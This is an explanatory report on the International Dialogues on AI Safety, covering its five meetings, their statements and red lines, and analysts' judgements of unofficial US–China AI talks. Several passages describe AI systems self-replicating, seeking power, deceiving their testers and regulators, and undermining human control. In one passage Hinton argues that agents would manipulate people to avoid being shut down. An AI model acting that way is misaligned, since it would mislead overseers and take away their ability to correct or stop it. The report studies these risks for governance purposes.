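# The International Dialogues on AI Safety: what participants, diplomats and analysts say unofficial talks achieve

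## The five meetings and what their statements ask for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where senior computer scientists from China and the West, along with governance experts, discuss the most extreme risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and sign a public statement. There have been five: near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024, in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. Each meeting is named after its location, as in IDAIS-Beijing.

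In diplomacy, "track one" means official talks between governments. "Track two" means unofficial talks between scientists, other experts or former officials, who cannot commit their governments to anything. The AI dialogue between the Chinese and American governments is track one. It met in May 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. In May 2026 the newsletter reported that the two governments had launched an AI dialogue again that month. The biosecurity talks behind the *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* are track two. In that statement, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) called for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing biotechnology. IDAIS is also track two. A few of its signatories work for public bodies,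 but its statements bind no government.

### Organisers and working method

Four scientists convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

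FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the Oxford meeting with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, as it recorded in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*. The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, has run the series since. SAIF began in 2023 as a "fiscally sponsored" project, operating under FAR.AI's legal status until it had its own. FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that SAIF had become an independent non-profit. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined SAIF's board.

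The one public assurance about funding is on FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, which says that SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs but does not name its donors. Employees of AI companies have still signed the statements, and the organisers Heide and Gleave signed each of the first four.

Each meeting lasts two to four days. Participants present research and debate risks and rules in private, then draft and sign a statement. In Beijing they did all this on the first day and spent the second with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but did not name them. In Venice policymakers joined for the later part of the programme, and in Shanghai the scientists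 again took their statement to senior officials and technology executives. Published accounts of the Oxford and London meetings mention no such session.

### Oxford, 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, dates it to 18–20 October 2023. CHAI published the statement on 31 October in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an essay in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, wrongly places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park.

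Nineteen people signed, most of them academics. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI).

They asked governments to require registration from anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. They also asked governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, would have to undergo independent audits of their information security and model safety. These developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave in tests and after release.

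This first text already uses the term "red line". Crossing one would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy, and governments would cooperate to maintain the means to shut systems down. Developers would have to satisfy regulators before release, and also during training for the most advanced models, that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories did not specify what the lines were or explain how anyone would shut down an open-source model after users had downloaded it.

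The participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The text does not define safety research, so a company could meet the target in part by relabelling work it already does.

The signatories also described AI safety as a "global public good". Such a good benefits every country, is hard to withhold from any, and is not used up when one country benefits from it. Economists expect such goods to be underfunded because each country can wait for others to pay. The Oxford signatories concluded that public and private investors should support safety work and that researchers should share their advances widely.

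### Beijing, 2024

The second meeting, on 10–11 March 2024, produced the list that the Oxford meeting had not. SAIF held it with BAAI, and 24 people signed the statement, 13 of them from China. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, joined the group. Signatories from Chinese companies included the chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, but no signatory came from a leading Western AI company.

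In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the participants set out five red lines. An AI system must not:

- be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", whether by making exact copies or by creating new systems of similar or greater ability (autonomous replication or improvement);
- "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" (power seeking);
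- "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons (assisting weapon development);
- be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" (cyberattacks);
- have the ability to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand its likelihood or capability" of crossing any of the other four lines (deception).

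The red line on deception is needed to enforce the others, because regulators would learn whether a system can copy itself or help build a weapon mainly by testing it. Those test results would be worthless if the system could reliably mislead its testers.

Several of the lines use words of degree ("unduly", "substantially", "serious", "consistently"), and a regulator would need to replace each with a number or a test. The signatories acknowledged this and asked for methods to make the lines operational before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They also called the list non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at future dialogues.

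They proposed that enforcement begin at the national level. Each country would register models and training runs above set thresholds, which could now be based on compute (the amount of calculation used in training) as well as capability. National regulators would then adopt requirements in line with a global standard, and an international audit would check whether each country's rules met it. Countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. This penalty is less severe than a shutdown, but it would work only if the large markets were willing to exclude one another's AI products.

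Developers would still have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, for example by "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". The statement also repeated the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety.

### Venice, 2024

SAIF organised the third meeting with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's account, gives the dates as 6–8 September 2024, while FAR.AI's page on the series gives 5–8 September. The more than 30 signatories were a broader group than before and included Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland; the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; the chair of the European committee that drafts technical standards for AI; and an executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator. Sam Bowman of Anthropic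 and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, also signed.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, uses the idea of a "global public good" more broadly than the Oxford statement did. The phrase had justified spending and sharing in the Oxford statement, but here it supports global governance and a request that states treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their wider competition over AI capabilities. The Chinese wording also changed, from an expression closer to "the common interest of the world" in the Oxford translation to the standard Chinese term for a global public good in the Venice translation.

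The statement contains three proposals. One is for emergency preparedness agreements, under which national AI safety authorities would meet in an international body and commit to a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, incident reporting, contingency plans, and tripwires that trigger a response when a system reaches a given point. The body might later set verification standards, with market access again as the incentive.

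The safety assurance framework deals with individual models and adds early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing one of the Beijing lines. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. A developer whose model passed one would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write such cases. States could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if it ran in conditions the safety case did not cover.

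This proposal is in tension with the admission, in the same statement, that scientists do not yet know how to control such advanced systems. If so, no developer could write an honest safety case for one, and a strict regulator would have to hold back every model above the threshold until scientists learned how to control them.

The third proposal, for independent research into safety and verification, responds to that gap. Verification means checking that another party keeps its promises about its AI systems. The signatories wanted methods for a state to confirm a developer's test results, and eventually another state's declarations about large training runs, without exposing secrets. They mentioned independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Governments and philanthropists would pay through dedicated funds, which should grow to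 "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development, though the proposal does not mention the one-third figure.

### Shanghai, 2025

The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025 in Shanghai, just before China's World AI Conference there. SAIF's partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. IDAIS lists 32 signatories, including Hinton, Bowman, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises Elon Musk's xAI. Two signatories came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that helps set Chinese AI standards. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not on the list.

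The subject was deception and loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Earlier statements had treated this mostly as a future danger. Participants now wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' efforts to control them, and they cited examples. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes this shift as the main new element in a statement that otherwise repeats much from earlier meetings. Concordia AI is not an independent source, since its chief executive took part in the meeting and signed the statement.

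Two of the three demands extend the Venice proposals. One is that developers should have to provide safety assurance through evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. The other is that the international community should agree on "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. In the summaries by FAR.AI and Concordia AI, these red lines are actions that a system must never take. Three of the five Beijing red lines concerned what a system is able to do, so a system could breach them without acting.

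The remaining demand was for research into "safe-by-design" AI, which means building safety into a system from the start instead of adding it to a finished one. This follows from the evidence of deception, because if a system can work against controls added later, more controls of the same sort offer limited reassurance.

### London, 2026

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, with the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. All four founders attended and signed the statement. It came out after the meeting and was public by 27 May, when Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, printed the full text in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) followed with an English summary on 3 June. IDAIS may have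 posted the text on its own site earlier. The American and Chinese governments had already launched their new dialogue by 27 May, so anyone looking for a link between the statement and that dialogue would need to know which came first.

In London, the participants turned from systems that escape control to people who misuse them. They expected non-state actors with very little capacity to gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities within a year, and wrote that "some damage is now likely". They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They reported that in two years frontier systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

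The predicted timescale had become much shorter. The Oxford signatories had written of an existential risk "in the coming decades", and those in Beijing of catastrophe "within our lifetimes". However, the forecasts concern different harms, and a one-year prediction about cyberattacks is much easier to check.

The participants asked governments to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and to build their own capacity to evaluate frontier systems. Governments and developers would agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached one would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay making it widely available. A "legal compact" would back these requirements, because the signatories did not think voluntary commitments were enough. During any delay, trusted defenders would get early access to the model so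 that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers could use it. Developers would verify the identity of people using the most dangerous capabilities and watch for abuse.

Delay matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and the developer cannot recall them. The signatories recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from these models' training data, but conceded that this would slow proliferation and not be a lasting solution on its own. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Rules on open-weight models would heavily affect China, where companies release many of their best models openly.

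The English text does not use the terms "red line" or "global public good". The participants wrote that some frontier systems could execute offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks. Such systems may already breach the Beijing line on cyberattacks, depending on how far they act alone and how much damage they can do, but the signatories did not address this question. They also did not repeat the Oxford demand for shutdown. They proposed measures to control who gets to use systems with dangerous capabilities and when, which presupposes that such systems will exist.

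The London statement describes the danger from criminals and terrorists as a "common threat" to states. It gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination, whereas the Oxford statement referred only to "leading AI nations". Rival governments can discuss criminals and terrorists more easily than limits on their own developers, and the NTI and CACDA statement of two months earlier had a similar focus. The London statement still includes loss of control among the broader risks ahead.

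The English and Chinese versions do not match exactly. The closing appeal describes the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English, but as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation.

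## The case that participants make

Participants make four claims for the dialogues: that Chinese and Western scientists agree about the dangers of AI, that scientists can settle on red lines before governments do, that the statements they sign reach people with power, and that governments use those statements when writing policy. The statements are public and show what the participants agreed, but the evidence for the last two claims is almost entirely what participants and organisers say.

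### Agreement on the risks

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed the Beijing statement, said "there was remarkable agreement" at the meeting on AI safety and red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024). In the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, Bengio called the meeting "an extraordinary opportunity" to bring Chinese and Western experts together. To explain the urgency, he said that scientists do not know how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'*. AGI means AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

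The scientists have different reasons for concern. Yao, who won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, told Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. A computer scientist can often prove that a conventional algorithm will return the right answer, but nobody can do this for a large AI model. In a speech the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, Hinton argued that AI agents will want to survive and gain more control, because both help them achieve the goals people set. He said in Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* that people could not simply turn such agents off, because the agents could easily manipulate them. Russell blames competition. He told Yicai Global for *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI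 'Arms Race' End, Safety First* that a weaker "arms race mentality" would let developers concentrate on staying in control. All three signed the Shanghai statement, so the agreement does not depend on any one of these arguments being right.

The agreement does depend on who was invited. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) came out on the day CHAI published the Oxford statement. Heide is the co-founder of SAIF. The paper advises organisers of such meetings to choose participants who will "engage constructively", for example because they are keen to improve AI safety, and to ask them to set aside broader disagreements about the United States and China. This is sensible advice for running a meeting, but following it makes agreement likely from the start. Ord's remark is good evidence that some senior scientists on both sides share these fears, but weak evidence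 of how many of their colleagues do.

Guest and colleagues also expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government on average, which might limit what they could say. The word "safety" can cover different concerns. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) notes that China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security, while Western governments base their approaches on rights and democratic values. IDAIS avoids much of this disagreement by keeping to extreme risks.

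A more modest argument for public agreement still holds despite these objections. Guest and colleagues wrote that publishing the result of a dialogue could create "common knowledge", meaning that Chinese and American experts would both be worried and each side would know that the other was. Without that knowledge, both countries might skip precautions because each assumed that the other would skip them. Creating it requires only that some credible people on each side sign. But a signature shows what a scientist believes, and a government deciding whether to restrain its own companies needs to know what the other government will do.

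### Red lines before governments

The claim that scientists can move first is correct if judged only by dates. The Beijing participants agreed on five red lines in March 2024, two months before the American and Chinese governments met for their AI dialogue.

That July, Chatham House, a British think tank with no stated role in IDAIS, argued that scientists are more comfortable than political leaders with uncertainty and scrutiny, and that their exchanges can "depoliticize" discussions that governments cannot. It cited the Beijing meeting as evidence that dialogue can continue alongside geopolitical rivalry. But it warned that policymakers can co-opt or reframe expert advice for their own ends, and that the value of these exchanges will depend on how their findings reach policy.

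Another, less flattering explanation is that the scientists gave nothing up by signing, whereas a government that accepted a ban on AI systems able to carry out serious cyberattacks might have to close a military programme. The agreement was also less settled than the list of five suggests. Six months later, in the text that Noema printed, the Venice signatories still saw a need to "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines".

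Nathan Gardels, Noema's editor and a co-founder of the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting, described the meeting's signatories as "disinterested scientists" whose ethical weight could correct the balance of power in AI. Several of them worked for or ran AI companies, so the description does not fit them all. A company head who signs a call for regulation may be acting against the firm's interests, which would make the signature more persuasive, or may expect the rules to burden competitors more.

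### Access to officials and use by governments

The organisers report that scientists presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the audience in Venice consisted of policy experts, including former heads of state. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes a group of policymakers who discussed with the scientists how to put the proposals into practice. The only guest it names is Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who left office in 1997.

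None of these accounts names a serving official who received a statement, or says whether any American official has received one. The announcements from Beijing and Venice quote only Bengio and Zhang, both founders of the series. They do not quote Fu Ying or Xue Lan, a Tsinghua governance scholar, although both signed the two statements and would be well placed to describe how the Chinese government received them.

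Outside reporting partly supports the Shanghai account. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported that Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, met Hinton and other guests on 24 July 2025, while the dialogue was under way. But it described them as guests of the World AI Conference, and although it mentioned that Hinton had signed the Shanghai statement, it did not connect this with the meeting. The Chinese government had its own reasons to welcome famous scientists that week. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed at the conference a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. Yao told Jin that the city could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance. The meeting with Chen shows that a participant could reach a powerful official, but not that IDAIS arranged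 the access.

Ya-Qin Zhang makes the boldest claim in the organisers' account of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. He said that IDAIS results and statements had been "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, as they formulated policies and regulations. He did not name another government or any policy. He was speaking in September 2024, so any policy he had in mind must have drawn on the Oxford and Beijing statements, the older of which was less than a year old.

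Zhang's connections make him a plausible witness to what Chinese officials read, but a less obvious one to what "many governments" read. As a founder of the series, he also has an interest in its success. A ministry can use a text as a reference by copying a proposal from it, citing it to support a decision already made, or circulating it as background reading, so his wording could describe very different degrees of influence. Only policy documents or testimony from officials could show which of these happened, and he offered neither.

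### Safety as a global public good

The Venice statement calls AI safety a "global public good" to set it apart from the wider rivalry over AI. Two governments that compete over chips and weapons could then let their scientists cooperate on safety without conceding anything elsewhere.

Some safety work fits the economic definition of a public good well. If a laboratory publishes a method for testing whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, developers in every country can use it without leaving less for others. Economists call this a "best-shot" good, because one successful contribution is enough for everyone. The London signatories asked for similar work in the text that Tsinghua AIR published, which calls on developers to release open-source tools for filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of training data. Publication also has risks, because developers can train a model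 to pass a test they have read, and a detailed test of dangerous abilities may be useful to attackers.

A delayed release is harder to describe as a public good. Suppose a company holds back a model for six months so that hospitals can repair their software. The company loses six months of sales, while everyone shares the added security, so each company would prefer that a competitor wait instead. If a competitor releases an equally capable model in the meantime, the delay may achieve nothing. Economists call this a "weakest-link" problem because security depends on the least careful developer. The term "public good" helps explain why companies won't wait long enough, but it doesn't give them a reason to wait longer.

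The London statement contains measures suited to this problem. Under the proposed "legal compact", careful developers would not have to rely on their competitors' goodwill. Mandatory screening of DNA orders follows the same logic, since an attacker refused in one country could order from another. The same logic also supports the request in Tsinghua AIR's text for particular attention to regions where weak biosecurity creates "shared vulnerabilities".

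Bengio has made a different argument for restraint that requires sacrifice. He told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that an agreement is in countries' rational interest: "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa". Each side accepts limits because the other does. This reasoning suits a delayed release better than the language of public goods, but it requires much more of governments. A country can use published research without trusting whoever wrote it, but before it holds back its own models in exchange for a rival's promise, it needs a way to check that the rival is keeping that promise.

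Keeping safety separate from competition is also difficult. Guest and colleagues warned that a safety dialogue could spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, and advised organisers to set rules against sharing technical specifics. Participants could still discuss concepts and policy under such rules, but the rules could exclude some of the detailed safety research most useful to share.

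The phrase "public good" has since acquired other meanings. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) applied it to transformative AI as well as to safety. In slides published by the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU financial watchdog, Bengio added that market forces and national competition alone cannot manage AGI. When Li Qiang spoke of AI as a public good in Shanghai, his first suggestion was to make it accessible to all, according to Geopolitechs. The London signatories, by contrast, wanted to delay or restrict the most dangerous models. Governments could therefore endorse the same phrase and still disagree about whether a company should release a powerful open-weight model.

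### The comparison with Pugwash

The Beijing statement says that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War, and that humanity needs to coordinate again. The obvious precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. In Noema, Gardels compared IDAIS with Pugwash, which he credited with a role in treaties on nuclear tests, proliferation and missile defence, and in the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

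The Dialogues' working methods are similar to those of Pugwash. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes invitation-only conferences of three to five days, with private discussions and a published statement. The first conference brought together 22 scientists from ten countries, including China. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash for many years, described it in 1967 as a channel through which "ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially".

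The best example of this is defence against ballistic missiles. American scientists argued that such defences would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. They reasoned that each country would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences, and that in a crisis each might be tempted to strike first and rely on its own defences to stop the weakened retaliation. Mikhail Millionshchikov, an eminent Soviet physicist, argued for missile defences at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964. According to British Pugwash (2025), he later recorded that he had privately changed his mind at a Pugwash meeting that year. He publicly opposed the defences in 1969, a month before the start of the official arms talks that produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

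This sequence shows how an argument made at an unofficial meeting can persuade someone with influence, who is then available when governments are ready to negotiate. It does not prove that the treaty depended on him, since Soviet leaders also wanted an agreement with Washington and had reason to doubt that missile defences would work.

Millionshchikov claimed far more. A 1972 draft report found among his papers lists six treaties that in his view resulted from Pugwash proposals. The report, on 15 years of Pugwash work, was meant for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and is quoted in slides held by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. Like Zhang's claim about IDAIS, it is a leading participant's account of his own project's success.

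Later assessments are more cautious. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, reviewed the literature and found a "fairly strong case" that Pugwash influenced politics, particularly the 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty. Kraft and colleagues judge that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly. They stress that its achievements are hard to assess because the work was informal and many relevant records remain classified.

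The test ban also had causes outside the talks. Von Hippel (2025) emphasises public alarm over radioactive fallout, especially after a survey found strontium-90 in the baby teeth of St. Louis children, and calls the ban an environmental treaty rather than an arms-control one. He also illustrates the limits of access to leaders with the case of Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for fewer high-yield tests, but was ignored.

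Pugwash participants nonetheless had closer links to governments than IDAIS participants are known to have. Communist countries sent official delegations, and Kraft and colleagues report that one scholar doubted in 1971 whether Pugwash could always count as non-governmental. By the 1960s, heads of state were sending messages of support. IDAIS comes closest to this on the Chinese side. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and Guest and colleagues describe BAAI, which co-hosted the Beijing meeting, as a quasi-governmental organisation with state funding. No comparable link to the American government is on record.

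Pugwash took years to earn official trust. It depended at first on money from Cyrus Eaton, a steel magnate whom many Americans regarded as pro-Soviet, and it eventually cut ties with him to protect its neutrality. Guest and colleagues concluded from this that AI dialogues need non-partisan funding. Outsiders cannot easily check whether SAIF's funding is non-partisan.

By the mid-1950s, secret studies had shown the leaders of the nuclear states how catastrophic a thermonuclear war would be, so Pugwash scientists could concentrate on how to prevent one. In Shanghai, by contrast, IDAIS participants were still assembling examples to show that AI systems can undermine human control.

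The most important difference is ownership. The American and Soviet governments owned the weapons their treaties limited, so each could carry out its promises by giving orders to its own forces. Private companies build and sell most frontier AI. Before a government can promise a rival that no dangerous model will be released, it needs the legal power to stop its own companies from releasing one.

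## How former officials and analysts judge unofficial US–China talks

Most former officials and analysts who have judged unofficial US–China talks on AI write about them in general, and the few who name IDAIS do so briefly and favourably. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts its first two statements among the track-two efforts that advanced cooperation, but Siddiqui works for SAIF, which runs IDAIS. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay-contest entry from China Focus, lists IDAIS among the research ties that survived a freeze in official cooperation. Former officials have said much more about a different dialogue, on military AI, and their judgements apply to IDAIS only where the two dialogues work in the same way.

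### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Colin Kahl, a former American under secretary of defense who led the US team, said at the event recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the two sides had met 11 times by January 2025. The participants are experts on AI and national security, whereas computer scientists dominate IDAIS. China-US Focus complains that foreign policy and military professionals fill most places in track-two talks on AI, leaving little room for scientists and industry.

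The organisers published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said at the same event that this privacy built trust. Early on, each team wrote memos explaining how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole thought the memos helped rebut the argument that a rival's carelessness justifies cutting corners.

The teams later played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, without revealing whose weapon it was. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. The teams also compiled a glossary. For its first terms, they compared the two governments' published definitions rather than seek a compromise wording, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

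IDAIS participants have a few days to agree on one public text. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people talk more candidly when they need not reach a public consensus. Still, a dialogue can combine private discussion with a joint text. Participants in a separate series on the digital economy met off the record in Beijing and then issued recommendations in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

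The Brookings–Tsinghua teams' best claim to influence concerns nuclear weapons. By spring 2024 they had agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who takes part in track-two talks on military AI, told NPR that this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue".

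Others credit the official talks. The newsletter AI Safety in China attributes the agreement to the governments' own meeting in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. In their account, the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, the unofficial talks may have supplied wording that both leaders could use, but not the underlying policy.

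A smaller but better documented example is the resumption of US–China military contacts, which broke off in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how to resume them. American officials then took the ideas into formal negotiations, and the two presidents agreed in 2023 to restart contact. No official has described using IDAIS in this way. In the military case, a government also brought its ideas to unofficial talks, whereas the IDAIS scientists want to send proposals to governments.

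Ryan Hass and David Edelman, who both served in the American government before joining the Brookings talks, made a modest case for them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust, because both governments fear that AI could draw them into a war neither wants. He said outside experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability", and can carry out long studies that officials have no time for. He hoped these experts contribute better ideas, but did not claim that they have better access than official negotiators. Hass described progress as "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances.

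Both points make the value of such talks hard to test. Officials can disown an idea from the talks or adopt it without saying where it came from, and supporters can always describe a fruitless meeting as preparation for a later advance.

### The Geneva meeting of 2024

Chinese and American officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) records. Both governments called it constructive at the time, according to Geopolitechs, but most later assessments are harsher.

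In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributes the failure to the people each side brought. He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on AI chips. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda.

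Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. According to a Townhall commentary (2026), the talks produced nothing because there was "no leverage".

Unofficial talks could fix the problem Hass describes by letting each side learn in advance what the other wants to discuss, but they could do much less if Beijing mainly wanted chips. The record up to 2024 is not encouraging. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits unofficial dialogues with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting, yet the delegations still arrived there with incompatible agendas. That same week, American and Chinese experts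 with close government ties were holding what DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) called a "deeper-diving exchange".

Singer thought official talks had a better chance in 2026 because China had begun to invest more in safety. He cited the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the results as similar to his company's. The laboratory was a partner in IDAIS-Shanghai.

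### "AI safety in parallel"

Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems because it considers this necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. A binding agreement would be welcome but not required. Through talks, the two would warn each other of new threats and share methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens or evade human control. Official talks would handle sensitive subjects, and track two talks would handle the rest.

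Sheehan recognises that a safety method may also make a model more capable, so he weighs the two effects against each other. He writes that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The numbers are only an illustration. Researchers have no common scale for safety and capability, and a 2 percent gain could matter a great deal if it were in cyberattack skills.

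He also expects mutual awareness, so that neither country assumes the worst of the other. Americans could not simply believe a Chinese official who claimed to take a risk seriously, but Sheehan thinks a long discussion often shows whether the other side has really worked on it. Meserole's memos follow the same reasoning, which favours detailed conversation over joint declarations because a person can sign a statement about deception in AI systems without having tested for it.

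Sheehan's plan is much less ambitious than the IDAIS statements, which call for verifiable red lines and delayed releases. MacCarthy and Schonander, who endorse Sheehan's approach and are among the strongest supporters of dialogue, would postpone red lines and release restrictions, much of what IDAIS asks for, until the two governments have rebuilt some trust. The London proposals also cover open-source models, but MacCarthy and Schonander warn the United States against using safety talks to press China to restrict its own.

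Singer and Tsinghua CISS agree more on what to discuss first. Singer, like the London signatories, prioritizes misuse that neither government can contain alone. Tsinghua CISS considers addressing misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

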